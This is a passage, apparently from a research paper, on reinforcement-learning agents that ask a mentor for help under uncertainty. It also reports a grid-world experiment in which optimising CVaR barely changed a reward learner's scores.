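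An agent can get the missing information by asking for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that plans for the worst of a set of world models and can hand control to a mentor. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more recent agent of this type, which is not computable. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) needs no posterior, because it asks for help whenever a situation is too far from anything it has seen.

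On the random grids, ValueWalk's policies scored about 75 out of 100 under the true reward whether or not they optimised CVaR. Optimising it made almost no difference because the learner had no demonstrations from most of the grid. The learner can use its reward posterior to request demonstrations where they would help most, as in Bajgar and colleagues' work on active learning.
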